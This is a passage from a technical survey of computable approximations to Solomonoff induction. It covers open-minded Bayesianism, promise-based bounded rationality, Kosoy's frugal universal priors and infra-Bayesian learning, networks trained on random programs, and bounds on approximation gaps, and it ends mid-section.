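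Suppose a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella and all five tests are positive. She initially considers two hypotheses, a clean kitchen in which 1% of dishes are infected and an unclean one in which 20% are. If they start out equally likely, the unclean kitchen now has a probability above 99.9999%. But even in an unclean kitchen, five positive tests would occur only about once in 3,000 inspections. Without collecting any new evidence, the inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. With equal priors for all three, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen, whose probability drops to about 0.03%.

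All these figures are conditional on one of the explicit hypotheses being true. The inspector cannot calculate an unconditional probability for any of these hypotheses, because the catch-all has no definite probability. Open-minded Bayesianism also does not explain why she thought of the strips, since it gives a rule for weighing a new hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter's rule concerns which hypotheses appear.

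*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and De Heide, 2021) shows that letting old evidence count in this way removes a standard Bayesian guarantee that the learner's predictions will converge to those of the true hypothesis. Convergence can fail if the learner never stops adding false hypotheses that fit past evidence too closely.

For example, someone could watch 20 tosses of a fair coin and then propose that this exact sequence had to occur and that the next toss will be heads. The data have a probability of 1 under this hypothesis and about one in a million under the hypothesis of a fair coin. Unless the new hypothesis has a tiny prior, it gets nearly all the posterior weight. When it fails, someone can propose another that fits all the tosses so far. A simplicity factor like 2^−K would help, because 20 random tosses take about 20 bits to describe. But if K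 is conditional on earlier hypotheses, the next hypothesis of this kind takes few additional bits to describe, so the factor barely penalizes it.

Sterkenburg and De Heide restore a version of the guarantee with a forward-looking method. It treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did, much like DynamicHedgeAIXI's rule for new models. The hypothesis can then gain only from its future predictions, and not from old evidence as in open-minded Bayesianism. The inspector would have to test more dishes before the evidence could favour the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated.

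### Judging hypotheses by their promises

A hypothesis can also be useful without describing the environment. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. Here a hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promise, which is a number stating how much reward the option will bring. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward for each decision. It counts as rational, relative to a given set of hypotheses, if it meets two conditions:

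- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total promised.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a known payment x, which varies between 0 and 1, or bet on a distant binary digit of π that it has no time to compute. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. This promise always comes true, so the agent's estimate can fall below x in only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the bets pay 0.5 on average, so the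 agent cannot keep estimating less than 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.5.

The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. To do so, it must almost always take the payment when x is above 0.5 and bet when x is below 0.5. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent knows every mathematical truth, so it could only prescribe computing the digit.

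Testing promises also works when the environment predicts the agent. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, option A gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program would choose A and 0 otherwise, so choosing B always gives 0. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would know that it was about to choose A, but would then prefer B, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose A almost every time, because the promise of 0.5 for A always comes true.

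Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that bids 0.9 and receives 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can be tested again after its balance runs out. AIXItl, by contrast, requires a proof that a policy does not overestimate its reward.

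The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. But no agent can meet the conditions for all hypotheses within its own time limit. If one did, another program within that limit could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, even though it promised more than the agent's estimate.

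The set of hypotheses is an input to the theory. It might contain every program within a time limit, or every neural network of a certain size. The construction requires only that a program can list the set, and it activates hypotheses in the order of the list. Oesterheld and colleagues prove what happens in the limit but not how soon it happens, which depends heavily on that order.

In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. If another hypothesis reliably bids and delivers 0.5, the tenth hypothesis on the list needs more than 10^21 rounds before it can outbid that one, even if it could deliver 0.9 every time. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the requirements and shortens the wait to fewer than 1,000 rounds, but the agent may then overestimate its rewards for longer. Even then, hypothesis number 2^100 would need about 10^119 rounds. A useful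 hypothesis therefore has to be near the top of the list, and the theory provides no method for putting it there.

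## Priors designed to be both broad and tractable

One way to put useful hypotheses near the top of a list is to write them in a language that suits the world. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is looking for such a language that would also let an agent plan and learn quickly. She calls the prior that would result a frugal universal prior. The search is part of her programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents as a route to AI alignment.

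### Four requirements

The prior should have four properties:

1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It includes models sophisticated enough for the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If no mistake is permanent, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn to act well with a good bound on regret, which is the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start.

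The third property is about planning when the agent already knows the true hypothesis. The fourth also requires the agent to learn, and Kosoy expects this property to be harder to satisfy. Even a good regret bound must allow for the password game, which no agent can learn quickly.

Solomonoff's prior has the first two properties but not the others. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the agent computable but typically leaves it intractable, as with AIXItl and the speed prior. Kosoy suggests such limits may fail because they are unrelated to how a hypothesis is built from parts. If one-way functions exist, short and fast programs also include pseudorandom generators whose output no efficient learner can predict.

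Small Markov decision processes (MDPs) are at the other extreme. An MDP is an environment with a list of states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Efficient algorithms can plan and learn in an MDP with few states if the agent can always get back to where it was. But priors over small MDPs usually don't favour simplicity, and they are too limited to describe the world, because a world of n objects with m possible states each has m^n states.

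| Objects with four states each | States of the separate objects, added up | States of the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 80 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 50 | 200 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.6 × 10^60 |

With 50 objects, the world has 2^100 states, so going through them one by one is as infeasible as enumerating programs.

### Environments built from small parts

Compositional polytope-MDPs are Kosoy's first candidate for a better language. A description combines small MDPs using two operations. One puts independent processes side by side, with only one moving at a time. The other places fast processes inside a slow one, so that what the agent does over many short steps acts as a single action on the slow process.

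Suppose a potter has a shop with a workbench and a counter, and each minute either stays where they are or switches to the other. A minute at the counter earns 3 coins if the shelves are full and 1 if they are nearly empty. A minute at the bench earns nothing. About once a day the stock level resets, and the chance of full shelves is 10% plus 80% of the share of time the potter has just spent at the bench.

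The fast process is the potter's movement, and the slow one is the stock level. If the potter spends a share p of the time at the bench, the income per minute is 3(1 − p) with full shelves and 1 − p with nearly empty ones. Both the income and the chance of full shelves are linear in p, and the language allows only combinations with this kind of linearity. The planner therefore only needs to consider p = 0 and p = 1 for each of the two stock levels, which leaves four plans.

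| Full shelves | Nearly empty shelves | Share of time with full shelves | Average coins per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| sell | sell | 10% | 1.2 |
| sell | make pots | 50% | 1.5 |
| make pots | sell | 50% | 0.5 |
| make pots | make pots | 90% | 0 |

A planner that looked only at the fast process would always sell. The best plan includes time at the bench purely for its effect on the stock. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this as a natural way to formalise instrumental values, which a goal has only as a means to something else.

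The shop has four states, one for each combination of its two places and two stock levels. Fifty independent shops together have 4^50 states, even without recording which shop is active. But if one person runs them all and cannot influence which one needs attention next, the best overall plan follows the best plan for each shop, so the planner compares 200 plans. In general, planning takes time polynomial in the length of the description.

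But if the shops compete for customers, they are not independent, and this description is wrong. Kosoy lists adding more operations and proving regret bounds for learning such environments as future work. The language therefore satisfies the third requirement but has not been shown to satisfy the second or fourth.

Another candidate is string machines, which build automata from smaller automata. An automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and has a finite number of states. To check whether a binary sequence repeats every 50 symbols, a single automaton must store the first 50 symbols, which takes at least 2^50 states, about 10^15. A chain of 50 automata, each checking one position in the cycle, needs only about 150 states per automaton.

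The full language can also describe machines that build and run other machines, which makes it as powerful as a Turing machine and just as intractable. Cataltepe and Kosoy therefore add complexity constraints and prove elementary results about what part of the restricted language can express and how long the machines it describes run.

### Guarantees when the true environment is missing

A tractable prior will almost certainly leave out the true environment. To plan well under a hypothesis, an agent usually has to be able to simulate it, so the hypotheses in a tractable class must take little compute to simulate. But *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent within it. Other agents add to the problem, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her,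 neither simulation ever finishes.

The usual response is an agnostic guarantee, which compares the learner only with the best option in some class, as the log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures does. Such guarantees are harder to get for agents, which see only the results of the actions they take. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) notes that regret in repeated choice problems can grow with the square root of the number of policies in the class. For 2^100 policies, such a bound guarantees nothing until about round 10^30.

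Another kind of guarantee allows extra regret in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. If that distance reduces reward by 0.01 per step, the agent may keep losing that much forever. Appel and Kosoy add that the nearest hypothesis typically has to be accurate in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often inaccurate in some states.

A preference for simplicity may help. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff's predictor can learn the predictable part of a sequence that is uncomputable as a whole. For example, if every second bit is 0 and the others follow no computable rule, the predictor still learns to predict the zeros. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes looking for similar results for agents and for priors with limited resources.

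Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that deliberately leave some things open. For each action, a hypothesis specifies a set of probability distributions, and the environment may pick any of them at each step, even to the agent's disadvantage. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. The agent's regret over T steps is

T × (the highest such value of any action) − (the agent's expected total reward).

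Suppose a courier can use a tunnel or a bridge. Under a true hypothesis, the chance of arriving on time is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the tunnel and between 0.3 and 1 for the bridge, with traffic changing in ways the hypothesis doesn't describe. The worst-case values are 0.6 and 0.3, so a courier with low regret must arrive on time at least about 60% of the time in the long run, without having to model the traffic.

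But if the bridge always gets the courier there on time, the guarantee doesn't require the courier to find out unless the class also contains a true hypothesis that implies a better result for the bridge. As Appel and Kosoy explain, low regret on the whole class means doing about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis implies. The vaguer the true hypotheses are, the weaker the guarantee is. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical essay that works through examples at the limits of the theory, judges the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents to be fairly weak.

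Infra-Bayesian logic is a proposed language for such hypotheses. It gives more weight to hypotheses that take fewer symbols to write. For example, it can describe a hidden state that normally switches between two values at each step but has an unknown chance, up to 10%, of staying the same. An agent that knows the starting state can be at least 90% sure of the state after one step, but this lower bound falls to about 55% after ten.

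*Infra-Bayesian Logic* reports that a simple version of the logic works for finite sets. The more powerful version, which allows statements about statements, still lacks a consistent mathematical interpretation. In the most natural candidate, a tiny change to two statements can abruptly change the meaning of "both are true". There are hints, but no proof, that the simplest form of the logic is easier to compute with than ordinary logic.

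### Efficient learning with incomplete hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for two kinds of infra-Bayesian learning problem, but their algorithm is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case. In each round, the agent picks a point in a ball and the environment returns a point in another ball. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the average outcome to the agent's choice, and it doesn't otherwise constrain the environment.

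The algorithm starts optimistically, assuming that few outcomes are possible. It picks the action with the best worst case among those outcomes. When the observed averages stray too far from this set, the algorithm enlarges it, which happens only about log T times in T rounds. Regret grows roughly as √T, so over a million rounds it is on the order of 1,000 multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem. An earlier version had a bound of T^(2/3), or 10,000 on the same scale, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement.

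Small changes make the problem intractable. If the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, even planning with a known hypothesis is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is computationally hard, which supports Kosoy's decision to list learning as a requirement separate from planning.

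### Tractable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity

In a series of 2026 papers, Kosoy sets actions aside and looks for complexity measures that could replace K in prediction. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) uses LZ77, a standard compression method that cuts a sequence into pieces, each either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has already occurred.

Her predictor finds every earlier place where the symbols of the current piece occurred and predicts the symbol that most often followed them. It then discards the places where the next symbol differs from the actual one, and begins a new piece when none remain. Each wrong prediction removes at least half the places, so the predictor makes at most 1 + log₂ n mistakes per piece on a sequence of n symbols.

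The Fibonacci word is a sequence that starts from 0 and 01 and repeatedly joins the last two stages, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. It never becomes periodic, but LZ77 cuts its first million symbols into 29 pieces. The predictor makes at most about 600 mistakes on those million symbols, and it stores only the list of pieces instead of the full history.

LZ77 doesn't help with the counting sequence 11011100101… because it splits the sequence into pieces that stay very short. MC-AIXI's suffix trees also fail on this sequence. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) introduces a measure that can handle it by also allowing copying between evenly spaced positions. Among the ten-digit binary numbers, for example, the last digits are ten positions apart and alternate between 0 and 1. The digits to their left repeat the pattern 0011, and so on. Fewer than 700 given symbols and copying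 rules determine the first 983,041 bits of the sequence.

The matching predictor runs in polynomial time and makes a number of mistakes at most proportional to the number of symbols and rules times log n, but Kosoy has no useful bound on its memory use. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction III*, gets such a bound by restricting the measure to certain sequences built by interleaving shorter ones. On the simplest of these, the new predictor takes nearly linear time and very little memory. She leaves open whether a more efficient predictor must always cover fewer sequences.

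*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) shows that copying rules cannot always replace unrestricted interleaving without a large increase in size. No one yet knows whether an efficient predictor exists for unrestricted interleaving.

All these predictors are designed for deterministic sequences. Random errors in 1% of a million symbols could break even a very regular sequence into 10,000 or more pieces, and the LZ77 bound would then allow over 200,000 mistakes. Kosoy's predictors also don't choose actions, so they are far from the agent that the four requirements describe.

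### Deep learning as a possible example

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers it plausible that deep learning is already learning with a frugal universal prior. Neural networks, such as the transformers behind most language models, learn to predict many sorts of data in a feasible amount of time. Kosoy notes in her 2026 papers that they lack a strong proven limit on their mistakes. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* suggests that a theory of learning from composed parts might explain why networks generalise as they do, or lead to competing algorithms with guarantees.

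One could test the conjecture by training the same network on many sequences and comparing its errors with a proposed measure of complexity. The conjecture would gain support if errors rose steadily with the measure, and if the network failed on sequences that have a short program but score high on the measure. Training may fail to find the right weights even when a network of reasonable size can represent the pattern, as with the output of a pseudorandom generator.

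## Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

Ordinary text makes it hard to test whether deep learning works like a universal prior, because nobody can list the processes that produced the text. Generating the training data from random programs makes the test cleaner, because researchers then know which hypotheses a network should weigh. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train networks on the output of a universal machine, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They wanted a network that predicts roughly as Solomonoff's predictor would, without searching for programs. Later work on the question starts from their results.

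### Paying for inference in advance

Drawing a string from the Solomonoff prior M is easy in principle. A universal machine given coin tosses as input prints strings with the probabilities M assigns them, so sampling doesn't require knowing which programs print which strings.

To predict, the learner must work backward from a string x it has seen to the programs that print x, and find out how their output continues. It could draw random programs until some print x, then count which symbols come next. But if the 100-bit program of the running example is the only short one that fits, about one draw in 2^100 will match.

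Amortised inference moves this computation into training. Training adjusts a network's weights on a large number of sampled strings, after which each prediction takes one pass through the fixed network. The network contains no list of hypotheses, and in general nobody can tell from its weights which programs count most towards a prediction.

In chess, training can replace much of the computation otherwise used for search. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned to imitate the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. The transformer reached a tournament rating of 2,299 and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles without explicit search. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, reached 2,935 and solved all the puzzles.

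Amortisation cannot make every inference tractable. If one-way functions exist, there are pseudorandom generators whose output no efficient learner, including a trained network, can predict noticeably better than chance without knowing the seed, however many of their outputs were in the training data.

### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next symbol, and training lowers its average log loss without explicit reference to programs or priors.

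Suppose half the training sequences come from a program that always prints 1 and the other half from a fair coin. Out of every 16 sequences, all 8 from the program begin with 111, and so does 1 of the 8 from the coin, on average. The next symbol is always 1 for the program and is 1 half the time for the coin, so 111 is followed by another 1 in 8.5 cases out of 9, or about 94%. Predicting 1 with this probability gives the lowest average log loss. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After 111, the program has a probability of 8/9 and the coin 1/9, so the probability of another 1 is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%.

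In general, let ψ(τ) be the probability of drawing source τ, and τ(x) the probability that this source produces x. The training sequences then follow the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) · τ(x), summed over all sources τ.

The expected log loss of any predictor equals the entropy of ξ, which no predictor can avoid, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and the predictor. This divergence is the predictor's average extra loss in bits, and it is zero only if the predictor equals ξ. The best possible network therefore predicts as a Bayesian with prior ψ would. If the sources are random programs, ξ is the Solomonoff prior.

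A real network may be too small to represent ξ, and training may fail to find the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that neither problem occurs. Genewein and colleagues define the amortisation gap as the divergence between the exact mixture and the network's prediction in a given context. They attribute it to limited capacity, limited training data and imperfect optimisation, and list finding practical bounds on it as an open problem.

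Training limits only the average excess loss. A program of K bits generates a fraction of about 2^−K of the training data, so an average excess loss of η allows an excess of up to about η · 2^K on that program. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the theory to such imperfect predictors.

### A prior that a computer can sample

M cannot supply training data directly, because a program may be endlessly long, run forever or print forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore set a maximum program length L, a maximum number of steps s and a maximum output length n. For strings x of up to n symbols, the restricted prior is

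M_s,L,n(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p of at most L bits whose output within s steps begins with x.

Longer strings get a value of 0. As the three limits grow, the restricted prior rises toward M. But for any fixed s, it excludes slow programs, whereas the speed prior only gives them less weight.

Some programs print fewer than n symbols before they run out of time, but most networks need training sequences of equal length. Grau-Moya and colleagues padded the short sequences with arbitrary symbols and excluded the padding from the loss. The network then learns to predict the next symbol, assuming there is one. This corresponds to a normalised version of the prior, in which the probabilities of the next symbols add up to 1.

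### Choosing which programs to sample

Most random programs are dull. Grau-Moya and colleagues used BrainPhoque, their own variant of a minimal programming language. It has seven instructions, and every sequence of them is a valid program. When they chose instructions uniformly at random, only 0.02% of programs were interesting by their definition. Grau-Moya and colleagues counted a program as interesting if it met three conditions:

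- It printed the full 256 symbols within the time limit.
- It had at most 100 instructions after the removal of redundant ones.
- Its output was not too repetitive, meaning that at most 70% of the output repeated at any fixed distance.

A sequence such as abababab fails the last condition. The sequence of binary numbers that defeats MC-AIXI's suffix trees passes it.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that sampling interesting programs more often need not sacrifice universality. Suppose Q is a computable probability distribution over infinite sequences of instructions. Suppose also that Q gives every finite beginning a positive probability, which shrinks to zero as the beginning gets longer. Running programs drawn from Q on a universal machine U then produces exactly the Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine V. Sterkenburg had proved a similar result in 2017.

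The proof uses arithmetic coding, a compression technique that can convert samples from Q into fair coin tosses and back. In outline, V turns its coin tosses into instructions with the distribution Q and then runs them as U would.

Prediction can fail when the conditions are not met. If each extra bit divides a program's weight by four instead of two, the weights do not form a probability distribution, because half the weight is lost at every bit. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, the resulting predictor infinitely often gives the actual next toss a probability below one third, although the correct probability is always one half.

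To apply the theorem, Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the interesting programs, one that chooses each instruction based on the previous two. Sampling from this model raised the share of interesting programs from 0.02% to 2.5%, a 137-fold gain before rounding. The instruction that prints a symbol became almost twice as common, and pairs of instructions that cancel each other nearly disappeared. The networks in the published experiments trained on the uniform samples, so the effect of this gain on prediction remains untested.

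Universality is also a weak guarantee. If Q makes a useful program 2^30 times rarer, Solomonoff's bound for that program loosens by about 30 bits. That is a modest loss for an ideal predictor, but the program's output would appear about a billion times less often in a network's training data.

### The experiments

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep information from earlier symbols in an internal memory. The four were simple recurrent networks, LSTMs (which have a more elaborate memory), networks with an added stack, and networks with an added tape. Each kind of network came in three sizes, ranging from 898 to 4.7 million parameters overall. Every network trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

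| Training data | Where each sequence came from | Result on new sequences of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix trees | a random tree of depth at most 24, with random probabilities at its leaves | the large transformer and large LSTM matched context tree weighting |
| Algorithmic tasks | one of 15 tasks, such as reversing a string, binary addition or sorting | the large transformer did best by a clear margin |
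| Random programs | a BrainPhoque program run for at most 1,000 steps | every kind of network beat a loose upper bound on Solomonoff's loss, and larger networks generally did better |

Grau-Moya and colleagues measured regret, the extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source. The results are clearest for suffix trees, because context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian prediction for them. In one plotted example, the large transformer's predictions almost match the exact ones at each symbol. However, the test contained few difficult trees. Half of all trees drawn this way have a single leaf, and contexts of 11 or more symbols were rare.

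Other experiments with known exact answers gave similar results. Genewein and colleagues describe networks trained on sequences whose statistics change abruptly at unknown times. Over 256 symbols, the networks' total loss was within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's. A network trained on one distribution of change points did worse on another, as does the exact algorithm for the first distribution. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on regression problems reproduced both the predictions and the coefficients of a Bayesian mixture. But all these problems already have efficient exact methods, so the results do not show that a network can replace an infeasible search.

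Random programs have no exact answer to compare with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on Solomonoff's loss from the length of each program after removing redundant instructions. A program of 10 instructions, for example, gives a bound of about 28 bits. The networks did better than the bound without access to the programs, so they must have picked up real patterns. But Solomonoff's predictor adds up the weights of all programs that print the same sequence, so its actual loss could be far below the bound. The comparison does not show how close the networks came to that loss.

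Networks trained only on random programs were also tested on the other data. Transformers became more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the suffix trees. This is evidence that random programs contain some reusable patterns, but the gain on the algorithmic tasks was small.

The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Their regret rose steeply after position 256 and was often ten times that of the other networks, of which LSTMs performed best. The failure probably comes from the positional encoding, which marks each symbol's place in the sequence, because positions beyond 256 never occurred in training. Context tree weighting has no such limit, so a transformer can match its predictions on short sequences without having learned a version of the algorithm that works at any length.

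### Long and slow programs

With 1,000 steps for 256 symbols, a program has fewer than four steps per symbol. A hypothesis that needs a million steps before its first symbol contributes nothing to the training data. The programs also received no random input, so this part of the study covered only deterministic sequences. Because about 4,999 in 5,000 programs printed something regular, the average results mainly reflect simple patterns.

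Long programs were allowed but hardly ever appeared. Any particular sequence of 10 instructions begins one random program in 282 million, so it probably never occurred among the 64 million training sequences. The 100-bit program of the running example corresponds to about 36 instructions, and drawing it once would take about 10^30 samples. The training data needed therefore grows exponentially with program length, as the computation needed for enumeration does. A network can avoid this only by generalising from short programs to longer ones with similar parts. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that regret rose with program length, but they did not test whether networks generalise this way to programs much longer than those in training.

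Slow programs are also difficult because of the network's limited depth. A network that simulates s steps one after another needs about s layers, and the large transformer has six. Some computations need fewer layers. For example, a transformer can represent T steps of a finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T. A model can also do more serial computation by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, but none of the networks in the study did so.

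Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) is also about training on random computation. Most of the later argument, however, concerns language models, which train on human writing.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor?

Large language models learn by minimising the same log loss. Genewein and colleagues argue that text, code and mathematics come from many different structured processes, and that a network trained on all of them becomes an approximate Bayesian mixture over those processes. They also argue that the theorem about non-uniform sampling helps justify this training, because human data resemble a biased sample from the space of programs.

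The theorem supports this only by analogy, because it requires every finite program to have some chance of being drawn. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even a vast collection of human writing does not cover the outputs of all programs, and that a transformer with a limited context is not universal. This leaves only the claim that a language model approximates a mixture over the processes that produced its training data. That class of processes may be very large, but no proof connects it to Solomonoff's class.

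Compression gives indirect evidence of how broad the class is. A model that predicts a file well can also compress it well, because its log loss on the file determines how small the file can become. Genewein and colleagues report the following compressed sizes as percentages of the original, excluding the size of the compressor. Both neural networks in the table were trained only on text.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
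|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla's results on images and speech are hard to explain if it learned only the statistics of English. But the small transformer, which was trained to minimise the same kind of loss, more than doubled the size of images and speech when it compressed them. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that small models can do well on several kinds of data if they train on them, but generally transfer poorly to new kinds. Minimising log loss therefore does not automatically make a model good at compressing kinds of data it wasn't trained on. Beating PNG also does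 not show how close a model comes to the shortest description, which nobody can compute. If the compressed text has to include Chinchilla's weights, it is 140 times as large as the original.

Two other papers make the connection more directly. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) summarise and oppose both in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. By their account, Young and Witbrock propose modelling transformers as bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction, and Wan and Mei (2025) go further, arguing that minimising the standard loss approximates the Solomonoff prior, so that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is an approximate form of Solomonoff induction.

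Without a measure of closeness, Young and Witbrock's proposal is open to Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and cut-offs. According to Zenil and colleagues, the later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the computable prior in its construction is already close to Solomonoff's. This is a weakness because whether a trained model has such a prior is the point in dispute.

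Zenil and colleagues object on theoretical grounds that log loss only fits a model to the conditional probabilities in its training data and does not favour short programs. They are right that the loss alone cannot produce Solomonoff's predictor. But when the data come from random programs, the model is fitted to a mixture that already gives shorter programs more weight, so the objection does not undermine Grau-Moya and colleagues' theoretical result. How far that result applies to language models depends on how closely human data resemble such a mixture.

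Zenil and colleagues also report an experimental test based on the log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures. A mixture that gives a predictor a weight of 0.10 can fall at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. The predictor here was the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, the frequency counter from context tree weighting. In the test, 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted sequences of digits from a set of 177,591 programs. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the estimator, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128. Guessing evenly among the ten digits would have given a total log loss of only about 80 bits. Over 256 symbols, the three models nearest the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others continued to fall further behind.

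Exceeding the 3.32-bit limit is weak evidence by itself, because Solomonoff's theory does not require a weight of 0.10. As Zenil and colleagues recognise, a lag that settles at 7 to 13 bits fits a mixture that gives the estimator a weight between 2^−7 and 2^−13. A lag that keeps growing is much stronger evidence, because a mixture's lag must stay below some constant, but 256 symbols are too few to prove that the lag would grow forever.

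The models also gave probability to continuations that none of the 177,591 programs produces. Solomonoff's predictor would do so too, because it includes all other programs. Some of the probability went to symbols outside the alphabet of the sequences, perhaps partly because a comma or a word often follows a number in ordinary text. The test is good evidence that most of these models are poor approximations of a universal mixture on short digit sequences. It is weaker evidence about the largest language models, which it did not include.

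Genewein and colleagues also cite evidence against exact Bayesian behaviour. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian that extends the data with samples from its own predictions should, on average, keep the same prediction. Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate this condition. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. This is correct, but without a bound on the amortisation gap, the theory is compatible with almost any deviation. *From AGI to ASI*, which shares several authors with the review, calls the theoretical case for taking current methods all the way to superintelligence "neither complete nor conclusive".

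Zenil and colleagues do not deny that a network can learn algorithms. But they think systems that construct explicit programs or equations and test them against evidence are better candidates for Solomonoff-like induction than a network that only predicts the next token.

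## What an approximate universal predictor loses on rare hypotheses

Training limits only a network's average excess loss, so large errors on rare hypotheses can go unnoticed. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng calculate how large these errors can be. Their theorems apply to any predictor whose average log loss is close to the ideal, whatever its architecture.

### The approximation gap

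Let ξ be the mixture that generates the training data and ρ the trained predictor. The approximation gap η is the number of bits by which ρ's expected log loss on a training sequence exceeds ξ's. It is a total for the whole sequence, so an excess of 0.001 bits per symbol adds up to one bit over 1,000 symbols.

Solomonoff's bound limits the ideal predictor's total squared error to order K when the true hypothesis has K bits. For a true hypothesis of prior weight w, Li and Teng prove that ρ's total squared error is at most about

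1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

When w is near 2^−K, the bound is of order K + η · 2^K. The second term is the extra loss that a small average gap allows on a rare hypothesis. A predictor that beats the mixture on common hypotheses could lose even more on rare ones, but the proof shows that this does not change the order of the bound.

The following table assumes a gap of 0.01 bits and ignores constant factors.

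| Length of the true hypothesis | Ideal bound, K ln 2 | Extra term, η · 2^K | Gap that would make the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 10 | 0.007 bits |
| 30 bits | 21 | 11 million | 2 × 10^−8 bits |
| 100 bits | 69 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^−29 bits |

Each halving of the gap extends the same guarantee to hypotheses only one bit longer, so a useful guarantee for the 100-bit example would require almost impossibly accurate training.

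### The rare-prefix construction

Li and Teng show that the extra term is unavoidable by constructing predictors that lose this much. A small version of the construction goes as follows:

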